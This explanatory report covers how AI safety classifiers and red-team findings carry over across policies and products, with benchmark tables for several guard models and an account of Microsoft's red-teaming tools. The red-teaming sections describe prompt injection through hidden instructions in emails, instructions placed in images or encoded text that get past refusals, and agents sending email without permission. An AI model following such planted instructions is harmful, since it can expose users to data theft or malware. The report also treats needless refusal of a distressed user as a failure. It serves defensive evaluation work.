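In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and run. They are versions of its existing gpt-oss models, trained further to reason from a written policy and label content accordingly. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and with Safety Reasoner, a similar tool OpenAI uses internally. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to label the text correctly under all of them. The other two columns are F1 scores on public datasets.

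| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The 46.3% accuracy is low partly because one wrong label out of several counts as a complete failure. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right about each policy 92.6% of the time would get this score. With five policies, 86% would be enough. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so a company that wants to enforce a single policy can't work out how accurate the model would be. The test is more useful for comparing models, and the extra training clearly helped. The gain was much smaller on the two public datasets, where most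 of the harms are conventional and the original model already did well.

OpenAI reports in its user guide that each additional policy in the prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. For a similar reason, Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o check one rule at a time. A company could do the same with its own policies, but checking 20 rules separately would take 20 calls to the model.

According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially for complex risks, and the gpt-oss-safeguard models can be slow and expensive to run on everything a platform produces. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and fits on one high-end H100 chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite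 Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's statement that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

OpenAI saves computation by first running smaller, faster classifiers to select the content its internal version examines. In some cases it also lets the user see the content while the check is still running, and steps in later if necessary. Filtering with small classifiers works well for familiar harms, but it gives up some of the flexibility that makes a policy-reading model attractive. If a bank forbids its chatbot to recommend a rival's mortgage, a small classifier trained to find violence and hate won't pass the recommendation on, so the larger model won't apply the rule.

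Cost and speed matter less when measuring a defect rate than when filtering live outputs. A policy-reading model can score a few thousand test outputs overnight, without a preliminary classifier and without keeping users waiting. A company could use this model for its evaluations and a trained classifier as its live filter. Using separate models also avoids the misleading defect rate of zero that results when the same classifier blocks outputs and then counts the failures among those it let through.

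### Why a good policy can be a poor prompt

OpenAI says that teams that already have policies for human reviewers are in a good position to start, but its advice implies that they would have to rewrite those policies heavily. A policy prompt should contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short borderline examples. Early tests suggest that prompts work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. Many companies' policies are much longer than that recommended length.

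Policies written for people also leave things out, because human reviewers can rely on training, past decisions and colleagues. If the tutor's policy says that answers should "generally" avoid violence, a reviewer can ask whether the Battle of Hastings is an exception. A model has to classify the answer without asking, and the result may depend on how the pupil words the question. The guide therefore advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

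Contradictions in a policy cause similar trouble. Suppose the tutor's policy bars descriptions of people being killed but also requires full answers to questions about the history syllabus. The company tests 1,000 answers, of which 20 break some other rule and another 60 accurately describe people being killed in battles. The defect rate is 2% if the history rule takes priority and 8% if the ban does. If the policy doesn't state which rule takes priority, the evaluator may apply the ban to some of the battle answers and not others, and the measured rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. According to the guide, policy writers should state the order of priority.

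Even a rule that looks precise can leave a lot to interpretation. One worked example in DynaGuard's labelling instructions uses the rule "Do not share internal company policies". A customer asks how staff inspect parcels, and the chatbot describes the three steps they follow. The instructions label this a violation but give it an ambiguity score of 4 out of 10, because the chatbot never says that the steps come from an internal document. Another rule applies only to enterprise customers, and it isn't clear from the conversation what kind of customer is asking. The researchers' convention was to mark the rule as not violated in that case, which nobody could have known from the rule alone.

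Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules and policies during development. This makes their labels more reliable, but DynaGuard's scores therefore come from clearer policies than many companies have. A company with a vague policy will probably get worse results until it rewrites the policy more clearly.

Editing the policy also changes the evaluator. If the tutor's defect rate falls from 5% to 3% in a month when somebody rewrote rule T4, either the tutor has improved or the rule has become more lenient. The team can find out which by rescoring the old outputs under the new policy, which requires no new human labels.

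### Does the model follow the policy or its own idea of harm?

The most serious objection to the third view is that a model may accept a policy, cite its rules and still judge content by what it learned in training. For example, in *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave DynaBench's policies to Qwen3Guard, a guard model with a fixed taxonomy. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 6 of the 267 violations and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. Presumably those six conversations also broke Qwen3Guard's own rules.

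Models trained to follow policies should follow them better than other models do, but their explanations don't prove it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to interpret. Ordinary accuracy tests don't show whether a model is following the policy either, because most policies prohibit things that the model would have flagged without one.

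A better test is to reverse a rule and see whether the labels change. Suppose the company collects 100 passages that make dangerous stunts look fun and 100 with nothing dangerous in them. It scores all 200 under the tutor's policy, then changes rule T4 to allow such stunts and scores them again.

| | Evaluator that follows the policy | Evaluator that always flags dangerous stunts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when stunts are barred | 100% | 100% |
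| Accuracy when stunts are allowed | 100% | 50% |
| Stunt passages whose label changes | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Other passages whose label changes | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The two evaluators look identical under the original policy. The last row matters too, because an evaluator that changes its labels whenever the prompt changes isn't following the policy either. So the company should also check that reordering the rules or renaming T4 doesn't change the labels.

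It should also try the opposite reversal, by banning something harmless. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) did both with images in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. People labelled the same images under five policies. The strictest prohibited even a kiss, and one of the more lenient ones allowed sexually suggestive pictures. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Piao and colleagues report that guard models trained on one policy performed much worse on others.

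Feng and colleagues built reversals into a dataset of recorded actions by AI agents. For some examples they changed a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy but kept the record the same. For others they kept the policy and changed what the agent did. They also reordered and renamed rules. The test set has 500 records that comply with their policies and 500 that don't. The error rates here follow from the precision and recall that Feng and colleagues report:

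| Model | Accuracy | Compliant records flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 42% | 6% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 45% | 27% |

The false alarms from GPT-5.2 and DynaGuard are consistent with models objecting to an action even when the policy permits it, but they could have other causes. DynaGuard, for example, was trained on conversations and may have struggled with records of agents using software tools. AdaGuard's lead is also less impressive because it was trained on examples from the same dataset. On DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B was more accurate than AdaGuard (80.1% against 76.8%), so each model beat the other on the test that came with its own training data.

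These figures cover the whole test set, which mixes reversed rules with other changes. A score for the reversals alone would be more informative. If every pair of examples requires opposite labels, an evaluator that ignores the policy will be right exactly half the time. One that is right 90% of the time must get both labels right in at least 80% of the pairs.

A company could run this test on its own products with little extra work. It needs outputs that people have already labelled as violations, along with the rule that each one breaks. When the company reverses that rule, the correct label changes without anyone having to relabel the output, unless the output also breaks another rule. For example, a passage that makes a stunt look fun and also contains a slur should still count as a violation after the company allows stunts.

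Some companies may not want an evaluator that follows every policy exactly. If the tutor's policy omits self-harm by mistake, it would be better for the model to still flag self-harm instructions. But a company that wants this protection should put it in a separate policy for all its products and report the result separately. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the tutor's defect rate reflects the tutor's policy or the model's own rules.

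## Whether harm categories carry over to other policies and domains

No real product would adopt a policy made by reversing a rule. Most real policies have most rules in common and differ in the details, so a company that reuses an evaluator is more likely to encounter a category with the same name but a different meaning.

Policies can define violence differently. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) lists the default categories of two published guard models for images. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision has "Violent Crimes", which covers unlawful violence toward people or animals. LlavaGuard has "Violence, Harm or Cruelty", which covers violent, harmful or cruel content. A photo of one boxer punching another is outside the scope of Meta's category, because boxing is legal, but fits LlavaGuard's, because the content is violent. The two policies could also differ in their thresholds, since neither description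 specifies how much blood is allowed, and in their exceptions, for instance for news photos.

Longer policies answer more of these questions, but their answers differ. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted individual rules from several platforms' policies. They found 15 rules about self-harm and suicide for YouTube, four for Discord and one for Spotify.

An evaluator may miss a violation of a new policy because it can't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but still applies the old policy, which allowed it. Both errors lower its score by the same amount, but an evaluator that can't recognise the harm needs new training examples, while one that applies the old policy may need only new instructions or a different threshold.

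### Translating one set of labels into another

To test an evaluator under someone else's policy, researchers have to translate between two sets of labels. The easiest way is to ignore the categories and compare only "safe" with "unsafe". A guard model then gets full credit for flagging a request for help with insider trading as "non-violent crime", which seems fair, but it would get the same credit for flagging the request as hate speech.

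Matching the categories by hand is difficult. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged the categories of nine safety datasets into 15. It relabelled every example instead of converting the old labels, because conversion "introduces mismatch and noise". Three language models labelled each example, and a label was accepted only if all three agreed on whether the example was unsafe and which categories it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 examples, and human experts handled the rest.

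Sometimes one set of harm categories can't be sensibly translated into another. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on conversations with AI companions, both with the model's original categories and with the paper's own policy. It reported no category scores for the original version because the model's categories didn't correspond to those of the test.

Mismatched labels can also make an evaluator appear to flag too much. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), researchers trained safety classifiers on one dataset and tested them on three others. The classifiers transferred fairly well but had low precision, which the researchers attributed mainly to the datasets' different standards for what counts as harmful. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require relabeling the false alarms under the training dataset's standard.

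### Nineteen guard models in eight domains

Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policies in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. Language models turned these policies into more than 1,000 rules and wrote examples that broke each one. For every violation, a model also wrote a harmless version, changing as little as possible. For example, a request for help running a scam might become a request for help spotting one. The labels come from the instructions that produced the examples, so an example that was meant to break a rule but didn't would have the wrong label.

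The researchers tested 19 guard models in their default configurations, so the models seem to have applied their own categories rather than each domain's policies. The study therefore measured how well the models work when they are reused without adaptation.

The main measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a guard model catches 60 of 100 violations and also flags 20 of 100 harmless examples. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 66.7 out of 100. A model that flagged all 200 examples would also score 66.7, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. About half of the examples in this benchmark are violations, so a model that scores below 66.7 does worse on F1 than one that flags everything.

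| Guard model | Messaging platforms | GDPR (EU privacy law) | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| LLM Guard (uses GPT-4o) | 76.8 | 74.5 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46.7 | 50.9 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
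| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Lowest of all 19 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Highest of all 19 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 64.0 | 89.1 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models specialise by domain. IBM's Granite models did best in finance and human resources, and LLM Guard did best on social media. But the best models did fairly well nearly everywhere. Granite Guardian 3B, for example, was only about 6 points behind LLM Guard on messaging platforms. The Llama Guard models specialised more clearly. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 6.0 on European privacy law. Results were usually more stable within a domain. Llama Guard 3 8B scored between 61 and 64 on all three kinds of social media platform, which is encouraging for a company whose new product resembles its old one.

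In code generation, none of the 19 models scored higher than a model that flagged everything would have. The same baseline casts doubt on the paper's finding that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 outperformed the 8-billion-parameter version on average (48.5 against 42.3). In every domain, the smaller model caught about half of the violations and only about half of its flags were correct, so it did no better than chance. The larger model caught just 7.5% of the violations in code, but its flags were usually right, judging by its figures. A company might be able to make the larger model more sensitive, but it couldn't do much with flags that are no better than chance.

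Many of the low scores reflect cautious flagging. On social media, the guard models' average precision was 70.1% and their average recall 47.9%. NVIDIA's Aegis guard model comes in two versions, Permissive and Defensive. In finance, the Permissive version caught 32% of violations and the Defensive version 61%. A team that tested only the Permissive version might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't recognize financial harm.

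Azure Content Safety unsurprisingly scored 0.0 in finance, because it covers only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. But it also scored only 33.2 on Instagram's rules against harassing protected groups, a harm it does cover, so that low score must have a cause other than missing categories, possibly a lenient threshold.

Newer versions of a guard model can cover more categories without getting better at the old ones. On Instagram's rules, the average score of the Llama Guard series rose from 29.4 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth, while the score for hate speech fell slightly, from 76.9 to 73.4.

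### A guard model trained on its own company's rules

The gaming platform Roblox built Roblox Guard 1.0, a guard model, to screen prompts and responses in its text generation service. The company's policy has 25 categories. Some are familiar, such as terrorism and hate speech, but others would be harmless on many products, such as profanity, political figures and invitations to leave the platform.

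Nandwana and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 384,233 examples. A little over half came from three public safety datasets. The researchers kept each dataset's own categories and definitions, so they didn't have to translate one set of categories into another for training. The other 174,000 or so examples were synthetic. One language model read Roblox's policy and wrote prompts designed to provoke violations, three other models answered them, and further models labelled the answers.

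To build the test set RobloxGuard-Eval, people red-teamed a language model, and three policy experts labelled each response. At least two had to agree on a label. Of the 2,872 responses, 892 broke a rule, so a classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 score of about 47.

| Guard model | RobloxGuard-Eval | BeaverTails | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 70.3 |
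| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5 | 84.8 | 82.1 |
| BingoGuard | 25.9 | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| NemoGuard | 23.6 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| WildGuard | 15.1 | 84.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5 | 69.7 | 79.4 |

Four of the six competing models score below 30 on Roblox's test, though they do reasonably well on the other two tests. Nandwana and colleagues conclude that these models fail to generalise to more detailed, product-specific policies. They also say that Roblox Guard did well without any task-specific tuning, which is hard to reconcile with its 174,000 training examples based on Roblox's own policy.

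The researchers also trained versions of the model with parts of the recipe missing:

| Version of Roblox Guard | RobloxGuard-Eval | BeaverTails | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.6 | 87.3 | 70.3 |
| No synthetic examples | 20.3 | 85.3 | 49.2 |
| No written reasoning | 82.3 | 86.5 | 67.0 |
| One fixed instruction format | 80.7 | 85.9 | 71.3 |

Without the synthetic examples, Roblox Guard scores 20.3 on Roblox's rules, about as badly as its rivals. Written reasoning and varied instruction formats were meant to help it adapt to new policies, but they did not improve its results on this test. The 20.3 is therefore the better guide to how well a guard model trained on other categories applies Roblox's, even when it is given them.

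It's less clear why the competing models did so badly. The paper doesn't say whether they were given Roblox's policy or used their own. About a third of the violations involve profanity, political figures, sensitive real-world events or directing users off the platform, which a general guard model wouldn't be expected to flag. But a model that missed all of those and got everything else right would still score about 80. Llama Guard 3's score of 3.5 means that it caught about 16 of the 892 violations if it raised no false alarms, and probably not many more if it did. It must have missed most of the 175 examples of terrorism and hate speech, even though its own taxonomy covers both. Perhaps Roblox prohibits much milder content in those categories because its users are young, or perhaps there was an error in the test set-up.

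GPT-4o's results suggest that a general model can learn a good deal from a written policy. When Nandwana and colleagues tested it as a labeller for their synthetic data, it scored 85.6 against human experts on a separate sample. It scored only 66.3 on RobloxGuard-Eval. The gap could be due to harder examples or different instructions, but the paper doesn't explain it.

The test is also a weak measure of how well Roblox Guard applies some of Roblox's more unusual rules. Seven categories have five examples or fewer, including paid random items (two) and requests for donations (five). Roblox Guard could get all of these examples wrong with almost no effect on its total score.

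Roblox Guard had mixed results on six outside datasets that weren't used in its training. It had the highest score on ToxicChat and SafeRLHF and tied for first on SimpleSafetyTests, an easy test on which three models scored 100. It was third on HarmBench, sixth of seven on XSTest, which checks for excessive caution, and last on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Training on Roblox's policy doesn't seem to prepare a model for other datasets better than training on anyone else's, although the synthetic examples raised the score on OpenAI's dataset by 21 points.

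### The same images under five policies

Piao and colleagues had no labels to translate, because people judged their images afresh under each policy. Google's Gemini model wrote the five policies.

| Policy | Prohibits, for example | Allows, for example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Telling people to attack a specific person | Hateful political cartoons |
| L2 | Gore meant to shock, glorified self-harm | Sexually suggestive pictures |
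| L3 | Pornography, fake miracle cures | Classical nude statues |
| L4 | Mocking national traditions, flaunting wealth | Fictional violence that serves a story |
| L5 | Nude statues, kissing, protests against the ruler | Respectful pictures of sacred events |

Piao and colleagues describe L3 and L4 as close to mainstream norms, but that description doesn't fit a policy that prohibits pictures of luxury car collections. The contrasts between the policies are still useful. For example, L3 and L5 both have a category for sexual content, but L3 exempts statues, while L5 explicitly prohibits them.

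The test set has only about 120 images. Half are harmful images from LlavaGuard's test set, and the other half are copies in which an image editor changed only the harmful detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. The researchers trained a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy correct answers. The scores are F1, except under L1, where every image is safe and the score is accuracy.

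| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
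| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The row of zeros appears because every L1 training example had the label "safe", so the model learned to answer "safe" to everything. Any dataset with only one label would have this effect, so the zeros don't strongly support the researchers' claim that existing methods can't generalise across policies. In the other rows, the largest loss on an unseen policy is 12 points, when the model fine-tuned on L4 was tested on L5, and some scores on unseen policies went up.

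The bigger problem is that the model was bad at following these policies before this training. Under L5, where 59% of the images are unsafe, flagging every image would score about 74, above the untrained model's 70.3.

The researchers' method, SafeGuard-VL, uses reinforcement learning with the policy in the prompt. Its full version first teaches the model to describe harmful details in images, but the researchers report results across the five policies only for versions without that step. The untrained model averaged 48.7. One SafeGuard-VL version averaged 45.6, and another, trained on edited pairs of images, averaged 49.4. QwenGuard-7B, trained on the same data as the 45.6 version but with supervised fine-tuning, averaged 32.8. So reinforcement learning largely avoided the damage that fine-tuning can do, but the best version's 0.7-point lead over the untrained model means very little on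 120 images.

The full version of SafeGuard-VL, prompted with OpenAI's content policy, scored 72.2 on UnsafeBench, an outside dataset, against 41.7 for the untrained model. It had clearly learned to detect conventional harms in images, which is a different skill from following an unusual policy. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the benchmark that came with its training data but 43.6 on UnsafeBench, which shows how much a model's own benchmark can overstate its performance on other data.

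### The harms that travel best and worst

Kang and colleagues publish scores for each of Instagram's 23 risk categories, which give the most detailed picture of what carries over. These are the highest and lowest averages across all 19 guard models:

| Instagram category | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Harassment of protected groups | 64 |
| Sexual solicitation | 58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 57 |
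| Malicious code | 54 |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 54 |
| Coordinated interference | 36 |
| Intellectual property | 33 |
| Platform abuse | 33 |
| Identity misrepresentation | 24 |

(The averages that Kang and colleagues quote are a little higher, at 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation, perhaps because they left out some models.)

Nearly every company prohibits the harms at the top, and a reader can usually recognise them from the words alone. The harms at the bottom depend more on one platform's rules, or on facts outside the text. For example, "Hi, I'm Sarah, a nurse from Leeds" breaks a rule against misrepresentation only if the writer isn't Sarah, and training on other policies can't teach a guard model who the writer is.

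The order may be different for images. On UnsafeBench, SafeGuard-VL had an F1 score of 89.0 for sexual content but only 50.6 for hate, its lowest category. F1 scores also fall when a harm is rare, so part of that gap could come from how often each harm appears in the benchmark.

Some harm categories carry over poorly because they are poorly defined. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), models of very different sizes and four architectures all failed on a category called harmful advice. They tended to label such advice as safe or to put it under the illegal act it described. The paper attributes this to the category itself, since advice is a way of delivering a harm and overlaps with that harm. The models also confused violent and non-violent crime, but the paper treats that distinction as real, so it recommends explaining in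 the annotation guidelines where the line falls rather than creating a new category.

For the company with a chatbot and other products, this evidence favours a shared evaluator for harms such as hate against protected groups and child sexual exploitation, as long as somebody checks the threshold for each product. It favours separate training data for rules that few other companies have, since training on Roblox's own examples raised its model's score from 20.3 to 79.6. The case for a single policy-reading evaluator is weaker. GPT-4o did better on Roblox's rules than any of the specialist rivals, but on the five image policies even the model trained to read policies scored barely higher than it had before that training.

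Before retraining the evaluator, the company could ask reviewers to judge its misses under the policy it was built for. Suppose a chatbot's evaluator misses 100 violations in a tutor for children. If the chatbot's policy allowed 80 of them, the evaluator was mostly applying the wrong rules, and the company should try new instructions or a new threshold first. If the chatbot's policy prohibited 80 of them, the evaluator is failing to recognise the harm, and rewriting the policy is unlikely to help much.

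## Whether red-team findings carry over to the next product

A company can review its evaluator's misses only after somebody finds them, and red teamers often find them first. Their findings from one product can matter for the next. For example, a test based on DALL·E 3's weakness with medical prompts might have caught a similar weakness in Sora before red teamers spent time on it.

But a finding isn't yet a test. It takes several more steps to produce something that engineers can run on other products.

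### From one bad reply to a repeatable test

Suppose a red teamer testing the company's chatbot pretends to be a student and writes, "I failed my exams again and my family would be better off without me. Anyway, can you help me email my tutor about a resit?" The chatbot drafts a polite email and wishes her luck. An evaluator for harmful content would pass this reply because nothing in it is violent or encourages self-harm, but the chatbot ignored the most important part of her message, that her family would be better off without her.

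A red-teamer who finds a failure starts by recording the whole conversation, the model's version and settings, and why the reply was bad, so that a colleague can reproduce it. She also sends the same message another 20 times, because a chatbot's replies vary. Failing 14 times out of 20 is a much bigger problem than failing once.

Next she considers which other messages might cause the same failure. Perhaps the chatbot answers only the last request and ignores earlier messages. To test this, she varies the cause of the distress, the practical request and the number of messages between them. Six causes, five requests and four gap lengths give 120 conversations. She also adds harmless look-alikes, such as "this spreadsheet is killing me", because replying to those with a helpline number is also a failure.

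Then she has to decide what counts as a pass. The reply should acknowledge what the student said about her family, encourage her to get support and keep the conversation open. "I can't help with that" would be one of the worst replies in this test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) instead treat refusing a harmful request as the safe outcome.

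An LLM judge can apply the definition to all the conversations, provided that mental health professionals label a sample to check it. After that, engineers can rerun the test whenever the chatbot changes. To use it on other products, they have to rewrite parts of it:

| Product | Test input | What counts as a pass | Likely mistake by the chatbot's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The student's message | The reply acknowledges her distress and encourages her to get support | |
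| Children's tutor | A similar message in the middle of a maths lesson | The reply also encourages the child to tell an adult they trust | Passing a reply that mentions only a helpline for adults |
| Email summariser | The same message, as an email from a friend | The summary includes what the friend said about her family | Failing an accurate summary because it offers no support |

The idea behind the test applies to all three products, since each might overlook distress that appears next to a practical request. But the definition of a pass doesn't carry over between them, so a judge that relies on it can't be reused unchanged.

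*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes real tests of this kind at Microsoft. Red teamers played chatbot users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. The paper doesn't report how well the chatbots did. The red teamers were also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for future testers, which would contain scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harms to the user in order of severity. Another team could build a test from these guidelines.

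### A common way to describe failures

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. Some were standalone models, and others were copilots, plugins and apps built around a model. The team looked for security flaws at first, then increasingly for harmful content as well.

It describes every failure in terms of the same five parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate them with an assistant that summarises emails, and the distressed user fits the same form:

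| Part | Malicious email | User in distress |
|---|---|---|
| System | Email assistant | Chatbot |
| Actor | Scammer | Somebody who needs help |
| Techniques | Hiding instructions for the assistant in an email | Conversation over several turns |
| Weakness | The model can't reliably tell instructions from the text it is reading | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | The user follows a link that steals data or installs malware | Harm to the user's mental health |

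The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful response is probably worse if an ordinary user triggers it by accident than if somebody worked hard to provoke it. An archive of only clever attacks would therefore miss some of the failures that matter most.

The weakness should be the most informative part of a red-team finding for other products, because it suggests which ones to check. In one of the paper's five case studies, a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program. A malicious file could exploit it to reach internal systems. Other teams can check whether their products contain the same version, and the fix (a newer version, isolated from the network) will probably work there too.

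Three of the other four case studies list inadequate safety training as the cause of the failure, which is much less useful to the next team because two products could share that label and fail on completely different inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that when a prompt produces harmful content, testers usually have little insight into why, or into which other prompts would do the same. The red teamer's theory about the student's message was a guess, and her 120 conversations will be a poor test if she guessed wrong.

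### What an old test can miss

Whether an attack works depends partly on the model's capabilities. Larger models can often read encoded instructions that smaller ones don't understand, so testing a small model with encoded attacks is probably a waste of time. But a team shouldn't delete a test just because its current product passes. The product may be safe only because its model isn't capable enough for the attack to work, and next year's model may be. Microsoft's red team noticed that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

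Results can also differ between types of input to a single model. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused to produce illegal content when testers asked in text, but often complied when the instructions were part of an image. A team that reused only its text tests would have concluded that the model was fairly safe.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that attacking a model alone may not reveal the finished product's weaknesses, and that attacks that ignore the product's filters and databases will probably miss others. Suppose a model follows a hidden instruction in 30% of test emails. A summariser that removes suspicious emails first might almost never fail. An assistant that can also send emails might fail less often than the model but do far more damage. A company can't tell from the model's 30% failure rate which product is riskier.

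Old tests are least useful for harms nobody has thought of yet. Benchmarks measure known kinds of harm, so the red team looks for new ones by hand. In one operation, it connected a language model to speech software to see whether the two together could run a voice scam. No archive of chatbot conversations would have included that test, but the next team can now reuse it.

An automated scorer may be unreliable on a new product even when the old test inputs still work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found LLM judges good enough for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations they had to consult subject experts. A test from a general chatbot could therefore run without errors on a medical product but produce scores that mean very little. An attack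 that changes how a response is written may also cause the judge to score it incorrectly.

### Turning findings into software

Microsoft's main red-teaming tool is PyRIT, which the company made public in 2024. Its history shows both reuse and the limits of reuse. Microsoft already had Counterfit, an automated tool for older kinds of machine learning, but found that it didn't meet the needs of generative AI because the possible attacks had changed. In 2022 the red team began writing one-off scripts instead, and it added features as it tested different systems.

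PyRIT has separate parts for connecting to a product, storing prompts, running attacks, scoring responses and saving conversations, so a tester can run the same attack on a new product by changing only the part that connects to it. In one exercise on a Copilot system, Microsoft's team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the responses in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft doesn't say how accurate those scores were.

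PyRIT can also change its next message based on the product's response. This makes it better at finding failures but worse for comparing products, because products that respond differently get different tests. A fixed set of conversations avoids that problem but becomes less useful as attacks change.

Microsoft (2025) has since built PyRIT into a service that customers can use to test their own models and agents. However, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, PyRIT itself tests behaviour that comes from the model. It doesn't natively run agents, use their tools or check whether the surrounding system enforces its controls.

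In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, which is built on PyRIT and meant for engineers who develop agents. Microsoft complains in *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) that the lessons of red teaming tend to stay in the report on a single product. With RAMPART, engineers write a finding as an ordinary software test, connect it to their agent through a small adapter, and run it every time they change the code. The test can check what the agent did as well as what it wrote, for instance whether it sent an email without permission. RAMPART's most developed tests so far are for malicious instructions in documents, emails and other material that an agent reads.

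Because agents don't behave the same way every time, engineers can run a test repeatedly and require, in Microsoft's example, that the agent be safe in at least 80% of runs. The number of runs matters a great deal:

| How often the agent is really safe | Chance of at least 8 safe runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 93% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 70% | 38% |

A test made from a red-team finding can miss a regression, although Microsoft says that once a team has turned a finding into a test, the problem "never silently regresses". If an update makes an agent safe 70% of the time instead of 90%, a test that requires eight safe runs out of ten has a 38% chance of missing the change. The test will then probably fail after one of the next few updates, and the team may blame that update instead. With 100 runs and the same 80% requirement, the chance of missing the change falls to about 2%.

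A requirement of 80% would also be far too low for the student's message, since it would let the chatbot ignore one distressed user in five. If the company wants good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 runs without a failure. A chatbot that failed exactly 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without failing only about 5% of the time.

*Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes Microsoft's other new tool, which starts from a written policy. A language model turns the policy into a detailed list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, which experts can edit. The software then generates test conversations, runs them on the product, and has an LLM judge label each result and cite the rule behind the label. For the rule "Ask the user before sending an email", ASSERT might generate one case in which the user has already agreed and another in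 which the request to send comes from somebody else's message. It also records which tools the agent used, so the judge can check whether the agent sent anything.

This is close to the policy-reading evaluator described earlier, except that the policy also determines the test inputs. A team could combine the two approaches by adding each red-team finding to the policy as a rule. ASSERT would then generate new tests for every product that adopts the rule, which might work better than copying old conversations.

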